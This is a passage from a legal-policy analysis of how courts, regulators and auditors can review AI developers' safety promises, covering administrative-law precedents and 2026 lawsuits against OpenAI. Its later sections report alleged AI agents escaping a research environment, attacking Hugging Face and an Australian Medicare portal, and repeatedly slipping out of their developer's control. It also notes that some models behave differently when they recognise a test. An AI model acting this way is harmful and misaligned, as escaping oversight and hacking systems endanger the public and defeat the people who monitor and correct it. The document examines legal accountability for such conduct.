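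More recent work is a little more encouraging. CSAFE is an American research centre for the statistics of forensic evidence, such as fingerprints and bite marks. According to its *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021), judges in a national survey underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, but by much less than lay people, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners did. None reported more than a week's training in the subject. Those with more training reported ruling more evidence inadmissible, though the survey does not show whether they excluded the right evidence.

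Training may help judges with easier cases but not be enough for harder ones. In a 2011 study of American antitrust cases, the economists Michael Baye and Joshua Wright found that losing parties were less likely to appeal when the judge had taken a basic economics course, and more likely to appeal when the case depended on complex economic evidence. Baye and Wright concluded that some antitrust cases are too complicated for generalist judges. Appeals are a rough measure of how well judges decide, since lawyers also appeal when a lot of money is at stake.

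*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) suggests that courts could use AI to query very large records and identify the assumptions behind a technical conclusion. That could help a judge with a developer's test logs, which may run to millions of lines, but it would be a problem if the defendant had made the tool.

Directors have many of the same weaknesses as judges. Most are not engineers, and nobody has shown that they are better at spotting a flawed study. But unlike judges, they can ask the staff to run another test the following week.

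### Bazelon and Leventhal

In the 1970s two American judges had a famous argument about how courts should handle technical questions they don't understand. The Environmental Protection Agency had ordered oil companies to reduce the lead in petrol, and the makers of lead additives sued. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the order 2–1, finding that the agency had misread the medical evidence. The full court reheard the case, Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976), and upheld the order.

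Judge Skelly Wright's majority opinion went through the studies in detail. In one, prison volunteers lived for weeks in a sealed chamber with lead in the air. Over 18 weeks at the higher dose, the average lead in their blood rose from about 20 to 37 units, just under the danger level of 40. The manufacturers objected that even this dose had not taken anyone past 40. Wright answered that they were in effect complaining that the study had not gone on "until the subjects were poisoned". He needed no training in toxicology to see this, and a judge could respond in much the same way to a developer who argued that a model's successful attack on a test network proved nothing because the network was not real.

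Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but disliked how the court had reviewed the evidence. Two of the panel's three judges had read the evidence one way and a majority of the full court had read it another, which suggested to him that judges would pick whichever reading suited their views. He thought it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence. He wanted courts to require agencies to use a decision process that exposed their reasoning to scientists and the public, and to organize their evidence so that nobody had to hunt for it.

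Judge Harold Leventhal replied that this amounted to giving up. Congress had let agencies make rules on the understanding that courts would check them, and he expected judges to learn enough to do that. They needed only enough background to tell whether the agency's reasoning was irrational, and should uphold a rational decision even if they would have decided otherwise. He wrote that no review at all would be better than a "charade" in which a court approved a decision without understanding it.

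The studies of judges lend some support to Bazelon, since a judge who cannot spot a missing control group will not spot a subtler flaw. But one weakness of his approach is that judges can disagree about procedure too. The four dissenters in the same case complained that the agency had relied on new studies without giving the public a fair chance to comment on them, while the majority thought it had given enough notice. Another weakness is that a company can follow a perfect procedure and still write a report that makes no sense, which only a judge with some of Leventhal's background knowledge would notice.

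The two approaches are easier to combine for AI developers than they were for the agency. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that judges generally may not require agencies to follow procedures beyond those in the statutes, which ruled out much of what Bazelon wanted. But a developer may already have promised certain procedures in its safety framework or in an agreement such as the 2025 commitments. A judge could enforce such a promise, if it is binding, without adding procedures.

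### Predictions, and who gets deference

Some years later the U.S. Supreme Court considered a prediction that nobody could check. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to estimate the environmental effects of power plants, including their waste. Its rule assumed that waste buried in salt would never leak, so it counted the effect as zero. Bazelon's court had rejected the rule because the zero kept a real uncertainty from influencing decisions about individual plants.

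In Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC (1983), the Supreme Court reversed this decision without dissent. Justice O'Connor wrote that judges should usually defer more to an agency's predictions in its own field, "at the frontiers of science", than to its ordinary factual findings. The commission had disclosed its doubts and deliberately overestimated other releases to compensate. Its staff had calculated that a meteor big enough to damage the store would hit a given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years.

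A developer's estimate that a new model is unlikely to cause a disaster is this sort of prediction. But O'Connor's reasons for deferring apply only partly to a board. Congress had given the commission its job, and the commission had worked in public, with some 1,200 pages of oral hearings and published studies that explained the uncertainties. A company's directors have no such mandate and usually hold no hearings. They cannot claim the deference an agency gets, although a judge who hears their case will be no better able to predict the future than O'Connor was.

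The U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) changed the law on deference to agencies, but less than is often assumed. Fishing companies had objected to paying for government observers on their boats, and lower courts had accepted the agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron, the 1984 precedent that required this deference. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies have "no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities", and that judges must decide for themselves what a law means, even when the subject is technical.

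When the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, Chief Justice Roberts left deference on facts and policy in place because the statute on judicial review requires it. *After Chevron* (Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, 2024) therefore warned against overstating the decision. In May 2025 the Court ruled 8–0 that an appeals court had given too little deference to a federal board's environmental review of a proposed railway in the Uinta Basin (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025). According to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), the majority went beyond *Baltimore Gas* by extending deference to nearly every choice an agency makes in such a review.

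None of this binds a Delaware judge in a suit against directors, but the distinction is useful there too. Judges routinely decide what a charter or an agreement means, which is a legal question and separate from how dangerous a contract is. If OpenAI argued that a contract or a lobbying campaign was not a "safety and security" issue, and so fell outside the mission-only rule, a judge would not have to accept that reading just because the subject was AI.

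### Silicone, vaccines and carbon

Three disputes show what happened when courts examined contested science at length. In the early 1990s thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, saying the implants had given them diseases such as lupus. Juries awarded some of them millions of dollars, and one manufacturer, Dow Corning, filed for bankruptcy in 1995. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer of Alabama, who was managing the federal cases, appointed a panel made up of an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist. They reported two years later that the research did not show that implants caused these diseases. The Institute of Medicine reached the same conclusion in 1999.

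In a 2001 report, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, compared two kinds of panel that judges used in this litigation. In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones had scientists advise him on which of the women's experts a jury could hear, and he excluded most of the evidence that the implants caused disease.

Pointer's panel did its job well, but it came late for Dow Corning, and neutrality was hard to secure. The women's lawyers found out that one of the four scientists had financial dealings with a manufacturer while he was on the panel, but Pointer kept the report. The panel had a lot of research to draw on, because many women had had implants for years and epidemiologists could compare them with women who had not. A panel on a new AI model would have no such population to study. It could probably judge whether the developer's tests were sound, but not how often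 such models cause catastrophes.

More than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. Their cases went to a special court that Congress created in 1986 for vaccine injuries, where special masters, who are lawyers and not scientists, hear the claims. The court chose test cases for two theories: that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and a mercury preservative together caused autism, and that the preservative alone did. Three special masters decided three cases on each theory in 2009 and 2010, and the families lost all six.

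Part of the evidence for the first theory was a Dublin laboratory's finding of measles virus in the intestines of autistic children. Stephen Bustin, a specialist in the laboratory's method, had examined its notebooks. The method copies DNA until there is enough to detect, but measles virus contains only RNA, so a technician must first convert the RNA into DNA. Bustin testified that the laboratory had obtained positive results even when it left out that step, so it must have been detecting something else, most likely contamination. A lawyer with no scientific training could understand this flaw, which seriously weakened the theory without requiring the special masters to work out what causes autism.

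The third dispute also involved Shell. Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, sued in the Netherlands to make the company cut its emissions faster. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, to 45% below their 2019 level by 2030. The figure came from scientists' estimates of how much the whole world must cut emissions to limit warming.

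The appeal court overturned the order in November 2024, though it agreed that Shell has a legal duty to limit its emissions. For Shell's own operations, it compared the company's target, a 50% cut from 2016 to 2030, with the 31% cut made by the end of 2023, and saw no sign that Shell was about to breach its duty. For customers' emissions, the judges looked for a percentage cut that a single oil company ought to meet, but found that the experts agreed on a figure for the world and not on one for Shell. They also doubted that an order would achieve much, since other suppliers could take over the fuel sales that Shell gave up. Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025.

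Two courts in the same city thus read much the same science and accepted that the danger was real, but disagreed about whether the science supported a specific number. The appeal judges could recognize a duty and compare a company with its own target, but would not choose a target for it.

### Which safety questions a court can answer

These cases suggest sorting disputes about AI safety by what a judge would have to decide: whether the developer carried out a promised test or safeguard, whether the people who approved the release were properly informed, or whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

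Courts can decide whether a promised test took place, and the evidence from the vaccine court suggests they can also decide whether it was a real test. Suppose a developer promises to check whether each new model can hack into a company network, and reports that the latest one cannot. An expert looks at the logs and finds that the model's tools were broken and every command it sent failed, so the test could not have shown whether the model could do this. The judge would need the expert to explain the logs, but would not have to predict anything.

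One way AI makes this harder is that some models behave differently when they seem to recognize a test, so a properly run test may still mislead. A judge would find that the developer kept its promise if it had promised only to run the test. But if it had promised to measure what the model can do, experts might argue at length about whether it had, and the judge would again face the problem Kozinski complained about.

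Judging whether the decision-makers were properly informed takes more understanding, of the kind that Leventhal wanted judges to acquire. Suppose staff tell the directors that the model failed in all ten attempts to take over a power station's controls. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures cannot rule out a rate that high with much confidence. To be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the staff would need about 300 failures in a row. A witness can explain this to a judge in ten minutes. The judge can then ask whether anyone told the directors, whether they asked, and whether the person who wrote the summary knew that it was misleading.

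The judge would still have to decide how much the directors needed to know, and company law sets a low standard. Directors who heard about the ten failures but not the arithmetic would probably not be grossly negligent. The answer would matter more if the summary had deliberately left out the sample size, or if the staff had run 300 attempts and reported only the ten that failed.

Courts are poorly placed to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, because that requires both predicting how likely the harm is and choosing how much harm to tolerate. Baltimore Gas gives them reason to be cautious about the prediction, and the Hague appeal about the choice, since Milieudefensie could at least start from an agreed global figure and AI has nothing comparable. The developers' own frameworks would not help a judge much either, because Stelling and colleagues found them vaguely worded.

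There are exceptions. If a binding rule sets a limit, a judge can hold the developer to it, much as the Dutch judges compared Shell with its own target. If the developer's staff, its outside testers and the plaintiff's experts all think a model is too dangerous, the judge has no technical dispute to resolve. Juries also often decide whether an ordinary product was reasonably safe, but they usually have an accident that shows what went wrong and a safer design to compare the product with. A court would have neither if a plaintiff challenged a release as too risky before it had hurt anyone.

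Lawyers will try to shift a dispute between whether the developer kept its promises and whether its judgment about risk was sound. A developer that skipped a promised test will say its directors judged the remaining risk acceptable without it. A plaintiff who simply thinks a release was reckless will look for a sentence in a safety framework that the developer failed to follow. The judge should allow the plaintiff's approach, because she can decide whether the developer did what the framework said. If the promise was binding and unconditional, she should resist the developer's argument, because the promise would be pointless if the directors could skip the test whenever they felt confident.

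### Reviewing the audit instead of the model

Some scholars hope courts can avoid the hardest questions by reviewing how an AI system was checked. Caputo calls this "deference to audit" and proposes it for government agencies that use AI to make decisions, such as who gets a disability benefit. A judge would ask whether the agency had put the system through a rigorous audit, not whether the system was right.

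First, the agency compiles what Caputo calls a Model and System Dossier. It records the system's purpose, the data that went into it, its performance, testers' attempts to make it fail, the agency's monitoring plan and every later change. An independent body then verifies that the agency has met the set standards. If it has, the court presumes that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. Challengers can still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias the audit missed, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general. An agency that skips the audit faces a more sceptical judge. The agency must update the dossier and give notice when a system changes significantly.

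The proposal would work well for the first two kinds of question if applied to AI developers. An audit report would show whether a promised test had happened, and the dossier would show what the directors could have known. The rule about changes would be particularly useful because a developer may test one version of a model and release another, which a judge could check by comparing the version numbers.

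The proposal is less novel in company law than in administrative law. The Delaware Code already protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert's report, if they reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and if the company chose the expert with reasonable care. Adding a presumption in favour of audited releases could duplicate that protection. It would make more sense for directors of a developer with a safety mission to lose some of the deference they now get automatically if they release a model without a proper audit.

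Audits have also missed problems. Blue Bell's directors heard that an outside sanitation audit had gone well in a year when the company had ten positive tests for listeria. Caputo accepts that judges can see whether documents exist but cannot tell whether they are accurate or whether the procedures were adequate. Judges must therefore rely on auditors for both. For government agencies, Caputo would combine internal audit units with outside government auditors and have a central body review the systems that matter most. A private developer has no inspector general, and it usually chooses its own evaluators and decides what they may see.

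Financial auditors have the same problem, since the companies they audit also pay them. But they work to detailed standards developed over many decades, and a court can compare what an auditor did with what the standards required. AI auditing has no settled standards like these, so a judge asked whether an audit was rigorous might again have to choose between experts, this time on the quality of the audit rather than the safety of the model. If she avoided that choice by accepting any report with an auditor's name on it, her review would be what Leventhal called a charade.

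A judge could do better by asking questions that do not depend on the state of the science. Did the developer pay the auditor more for a favourable result, or could it dismiss the auditor for a bad one? How many days did the auditor have, and did the audit cover the version the developer released? Did the developer refuse to hand over anything the auditor asked for? A developer could answer all of these questions well and still release a dangerous model, but a bad answer to any of them would be a good reason to withhold the presumption.

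An unfavourable audit would be the most useful technical evidence for a court. If an independent auditor reports that a model's safeguards fall short of the developer's own limit, and the directors release the model the next day, the judge can ask them what they made of the report and whether they had a reason for going ahead that their mission allowed. She can do this without deciding whether the auditor was right.

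## Lawsuits over safety claims and public danger

Governments and campaigners filed several suits against AI developers in 2026 that don't depend on whether the company still cares about safety. The plaintiffs compare what a company told the public about safety with what it did, or they argue that its conduct endangered the public. They can sue without relying on a charter, a gift or a block of shares. The business judgment rule is little help to the defendants, because it doesn't excuse a company from laws that apply to everyone.

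### California's complaint

On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. On the first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and the section of the Civil Code that lets officials act against public nuisances. He cites no charity law there, although his office supervises the Foundation as a charity.

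Bonta has proved none of his allegations yet. He alleges that in July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their research environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. By his account, OpenAI knew that its models behaved unpredictably and deliberately tested them without the safeguards it builds into released models. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

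In his deception claim, he alleges that OpenAI had told the public it monitored its models robustly, tested them in secure environments, and ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He says these assurances were misleading because OpenAI was breaking its own internal policies and continuing tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

Bonta also alleges that after his office subpoenaed OpenAI, the company admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A judge would need to know what OpenAI counted, since a loss of control could be anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to one breaking into a government database.

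Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI failed to notice it for days. Both can be true, and the failure to notice may be his best evidence of deception. If a company promises constant oversight and then learns from the victim that its agents have escaped, it will struggle to defend that promise even if nobody meant to lie.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. If every lab has the problem, OpenAI can argue that its conduct was no worse than normal, but that doesn't answer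 the deception claim, which concerns what OpenAI promised before the attack.

In the latest public development, Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", The News International reported the next day. The press had reported no ruling by then. Defendants in California normally have 30 days from receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

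### What counts as unfair competition

The Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", even when no competitor is involved. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public, and an attorney general does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived. California's courts have not settled on one test for "unfair", but a common one weighs the harm a practice does against the company's reasons for it.

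Intent therefore matters much less here than it did in Musk v. Altman, where the lawyers had to argue about what Brockman meant in his private notes. The time limit is also easier to meet, because it is four years and the attack happened in July.

Bonta wants an order changing OpenAI's practices, the return of money that people lost because of them, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each responsible defendant, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. A defendant would owe $200,000 if each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, and up to $2.5 billion if a million Californians had each received one misleading assurance and each assurance counted.

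California courts have accepted the larger kind of violation count. In 2020 a San Diego judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $344 million for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. He based the penalty on the number of misleading materials the company had distributed. An appeals court later upheld about $302 million of it.

OpenAI could also argue that the Constitution protects its statements about AI safety as part of a public debate. Nike made this argument after an activist, Marc Kasky, sued it under the same law for allegedly lying about conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that a company's factual claims about its own operations, when made to potential customers, are commercial speech, which a state may punish if it misleads. Nike settled the next year. By that reasoning, OpenAI could speak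 freely about whether AI will end badly but would have to be accurate about how it tests its models.

### Cigarettes, health insurance and solar panels

United States v. Philip Morris is the best example of a court comparing a company's public statements with its internal research. The federal government sued the big cigarette makers in 1999 under a racketeering law. It had to prove a scheme to defraud, which includes intent, so its task was harder than Bonta's.

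In January 1954 the companies had published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. Eleven months earlier, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, one of the companies, had surveyed the research and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the connection.

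Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury over nine months. In 2006, in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages, she found that the companies had deceived the public for about fifty years about disease, addiction and "light" cigarettes. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009. By the time of the trial hardly anyone doubted that smoking causes cancer, so the important question was what the companies had known while denying it. The 1954 promise to put health first resembles a safety mission, but Kessler did not have to decide when the companies had abandoned it, or whether they had ever meant it.

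An AI case would be harder because Kessler had an enormous collection of internal documents, built up over decades of lawsuits, and the companies' own scientists had largely agreed with each other. At an AI developer, one engineer may think a test environment is secure while another thinks it is insecure. A plaintiff who finds only the second engineer's memo has not shown that the company knew its assurances were false. Bonta can avoid some of this difficulty because he can show that a statement was likely to deceive without proving that the company knew it was false.

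The remedy also came late. Kessler could not make the companies give up their past profits because an appeals court had ruled that the racketeering law did not allow it. She ordered them to publish corrections instead. After years of argument over the wording, the first appeared in November 2017, eighteen years after the government sued. An AI developer could replace its models many times in that period.

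In Singh v. Cigna (2019), investors lost a securities fraud suit against a health insurer because the company's statements were too vague. Cigna had told them that it had "established policies and procedures" to follow the rules of Medicare, the government health programme mainly for older people. Its executives had also praised integrity in a published code of ethics. In January 2016 regulators barred Cigna from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious compliance failures. Its shares fell, and the investors sued.

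The federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the case. The judges called the statements "banal and vague" and treated the code of ethics as puffery, which is talk so general that no sensible person would rely on it. Cigna would therefore have won even if its executives had not believed what they wrote.

Five years earlier, the same court had let investors proceed with a claim against JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels. The company had described its pollution-control equipment and said that its environmental teams were on duty 24 hours a day. The investors alleged that it already knew the equipment was failing to stop pollution. The Cigna panel later attributed the different results to the confident detail in JinkoSolar's account.

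These two cases concerned investors under federal law, and a California judge need not follow them, although California's courts also excuse puffery. If she did, OpenAI's mission would be almost useless as evidence of deception, because no court is likely to hold that "benefits all of humanity" is specific enough to mislead a customer. A promise of constant oversight is much closer to the solar company's claim about its round-the-clock teams. Bonta mostly paraphrases OpenAI's assurances in his introduction, and their exact wording will matter a great deal. "We aim to test in secure environments" would be far easier to defend than "we test only in isolated environments, and staff watch every run".

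### Public nuisance

Bonta's other claim is public nuisance, which does not depend on what OpenAI said. A typical public nuisance is a factory whose smoke drifts over a town. California's Civil Code covers anything that harms health or interferes with the enjoyment of life or property, if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and a judge can then order the defendant to end it.

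Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. He thinks a future loss of control could endanger almost any product or service that relies on a computer system or an internet connection. OpenAI can reply that its agents attacked particular organizations, which can sue for their own losses, and that the danger to everyone else is a prediction. It can also say that it has since strengthened its safeguards, so a judge may have nothing left to stop.

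California's most useful precedent is probably a suit over lead paint. Ten cities and counties sued paint manufacturers, and in 2017 an appeal court upheld a finding of public nuisance against three of them. The plaintiffs had to prove that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The three companies settled for $305 million in 2019, nineteen years after the case began.

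Courts elsewhere have been less willing to extend the idea. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers because it did not think nuisance law should cover the marketing of a lawful product. That decision would help OpenAI less than it would help a drug company. California's complaint is about OpenAI's own experiments, not what customers did with a product it sold them, so the case is closer to that of the factory emitting smoke.

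The nuisance claim is difficult because a judge has to decide whether a danger is "unreasonable" by weighing how serious it is against the value of the activity. That is close to asking whether the remaining risk was acceptable, which is the question courts answer worst. The nuisance claim therefore raises technical disputes that the deception claim mostly avoids. The July attack at least gives the judge an accident to examine.

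### Why California left out charity law

Campaigners had been asking Bonta for years to bring a charity-law case against OpenAI. In 2024 Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* urged him to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status. Before the restructuring closed, the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asked him to sue and move the assets to independent nonprofits that would pursue the purposes "forsaken by OpenAI". After Musk's lawsuit produced new evidence, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition called on him to revisit his agreement with the company, according to an Economic Security Project press release.

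Bonta doesn't say in his introduction why he used other laws, so any explanation is an inference. The most likely one is that his claims are easier to prove. In a charity case, he would have to show that the directors had departed from a purpose whose central phrase is very broad, and he would probably need to know what they had discussed in private. For the deception claim, he can start from public statements and a well-documented attack.

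The 2025 commitments may also have discouraged California's attorney general from suing. If he now argued that the restructuring had betrayed the charity, OpenAI would first ask why he had let it go ahead. He could still sue over later conduct or a broken commitment. He had been wary of the mission question earlier, too. When his office declined to join Musk's case in April 2025, it wrote that it did not see how the case served the public interest, according to Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

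Bonta's office may have relied on consumer law simply because consumer lawyers tend to use it. The first lawyer listed under his name, Nicklas Akers, has headed the office's consumer protection section.

Because of this choice, the Foundation is a defendant, and a court could order it to pay penalties to California even though it is a charity meant to benefit all of humanity. In a charity case, Bonta could instead have treated it as the victim and asked the court to protect its assets from the people running the company.

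### Florida and the suit to stop frontier development

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, mainly over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to children and other users. He uses OpenAI's move from nonprofit to business to argue that money overtook its safety mission, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. None of the ten counts that PPC Land lists is for abandoning a mission; they include deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, defective design and fraudulent misrepresentation. Uthmeier uses the corporate history to explain why OpenAI might have done these things, but he could win even if a jury rejected that explanation.

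In September he asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards, though the timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused the pause. Eight other states sued in October, seeking an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. A judge who granted that order would have to decide what human values are and then supervise compliance.

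The most ambitious suit came on 12 November, four days before Bonta's, when Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies in the same San Francisco court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), named after the first plaintiff, relies only on that law, and the groups want a court order, not money.

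The plaintiffs want the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices they call unlawful. Two are research aims, namely recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and the pursuit of AGI or superintelligence. The others are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack into other people's computers, or can escape their developers' control. Breaking into computers is already illegal, but Congress and California have not banned the research, so the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that it is unfair or a nuisance.

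Before that, they have to show that they may sue at all. Since 2004 private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association that had spent staff time resisting an insurer's policy, but held that resources used only to prepare for the lawsuit would not count. The AI companies will presumably answer that these groups campaign against dangerous technology anyway.

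The case does not depend on any company's mission. The plaintiffs want the same order against Google and Meta, which have no binding safety mission, as against OpenAI and Anthropic. They quote the companies' leaders extensively, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about one in four. Such a warning helps a company against a charge of deception because it told the public about the danger, but in a nuisance case it is evidence that the company knew about the danger. A developer that counts candour about AI's risks as part of its safety mission therefore creates evidence against itself by following that mission.

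If the court granted the order, a developer would have to stop work even if its directors had followed their mission perfectly. By contrast, a separate lawsuit accuses several of the same companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Bot Mutiny. No court had ruled on the nonprofits' case when Bot Mutiny described it on 13 November.

### What each claim would show about the mission

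| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | What a win would show about the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive statements, brought by a state | A statement specific enough to check and likely to mislead the public | The developer misdescribed its safety work, perhaps by accident |
| Fraud, as in Philip Morris | A false statement, knowledge and intent to deceive | Its leaders hid what they knew, which is close to disloyalty |
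| Investor fraud, as in Cigna | A false and specific statement that mattered to investors, knowledge or recklessness, and a loss | It misled the people who financed it |
| Unlawful practice | A breach of another law | It depends on the law, and breaking a binding safety framework would come closest |
| Public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable danger to many people | Its conduct was dangerous, however sincere its directors were |
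| Unfair practice, brought by nonprofits | Harm that outweighs the reasons for the practice, and a loss of their own | The work is too dangerous for any company, including a faithful one |

A judge could find that OpenAI's assurances were false because its monitoring was poorly designed, without ruling on Bonta's accusation about growth. A developer could also abandon its mission without deceiving anyone. If it truthfully announced that it would cut safety testing in half to release models sooner, a deception claim over that announcement would fail.

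A win could still help a later mission case. Courts often prevent a party from disputing a fact again if an earlier court had to decide it to reach its judgment. If a judge found that OpenAI had known its test environment was unsafe and had told the public otherwise, an attorney general enforcing the mission-only rule could start from that finding. She would still have to connect it to the directors and their motives. A settlement would give her much less, because companies usually settle without admitting anything.

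These suits may also make developers say less. During Kasky's case, Nike decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002. A developer's lawyers could likewise advise it to replace a detailed account of its monitoring with a general statement that it takes safety seriously. The safety frameworks that California requires would limit how much the developer could leave out.

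## What attorneys general, regulators and outside evaluators can do that courts cannot

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been dealing with OpenAI for more than two years before he sued it in November 2026. Attorneys general, regulators and outside evaluators, unlike judges, can start asking questions when they like, sometimes before a developer acts. But much of what they know about AI companies has come from the companies themselves.

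### Eighteen months of bargaining

In California's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta wrote that his office had spent a year and a half investigating OpenAI's first restructuring plan and then the revised one. He listed concessions on the use of charitable assets, on safety, and on keeping the company in California. A judge could not have negotiated these concessions, because judges can only decide the claims before them. For example, no law entitles the chair of a nonprofit's safety committee to attend board meetings of the company the nonprofit controls, but Bonta and Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings could ask for that.

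They could ask because OpenAI needed them not to object. The Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed to invest up to $40 billion, which would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Musk's pending lawsuit may have added to the pressure, though OpenAI credited its change of plan partly to talks with the two offices.

The attorneys general used up most of this leverage when the deal closed. They can still object in advance to the few changes that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of mission. OpenAI does not need their consent to release a model.

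### Supervision after the deal

Delaware Attorney General Kathleen Jennings promised that her office and that of California Attorney General Rob Bonta would monitor OpenAI every quarter, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*. She said she would sue if she had to, and that she expected the safety expert on the nonprofit's board to report any problems immediately.

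Those checks are private, so the events of 2026 are the best evidence of what they can achieve. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. It could not have used a quarterly meeting to warn officials about something it had not noticed. Even when somebody at a developer does know about an incident, officials may find out late. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

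Bonta's office then opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 30 September OpenAI announced that it had sent notices to 100 outside organizations that might have been affected by its models' misbehaviour, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

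Seven weeks later Bonta complained that his subpoenas had produced only a "smattering" of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He accused OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. This is only Bonta's account, and a company that expects a lawsuit has ordinary reasons to redact, including the risk of publishing a security flaw it hasn't fixed. The exchange was still of some use, because OpenAI admitted the 80-odd losses of control to his office.

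The California attorney general's main advantage over a private plaintiff is that he can demand documents before he files a suit. If a company refuses an investigative subpoena, he has to ask a judge to order it to comply, as anyone else would. Now that he has sued, he can use the ordinary process for exchanging evidence, under a judge who can punish either side for withholding it.

### The safety committee's record

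The attorneys general put much of their trust in OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and most of what the public knows about its decisions came out in court. In an interview days after the 2025 deal, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or change a release, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

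Six months later, when asked much the same question while testifying in Musk v. Altman, he disclosed that the committee had twice asked for a delay. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, do not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. Still, his answer was better than the one he had given in the interview, even though the trial was not supposed to be about AI safety.

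OpenAI has held back models since then, but it is unclear what part the committee played. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it would slow work on its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, and would wait until it had the right safeguards. It released the model 27 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, stronger barriers against harmful hacking and wider monitoring.

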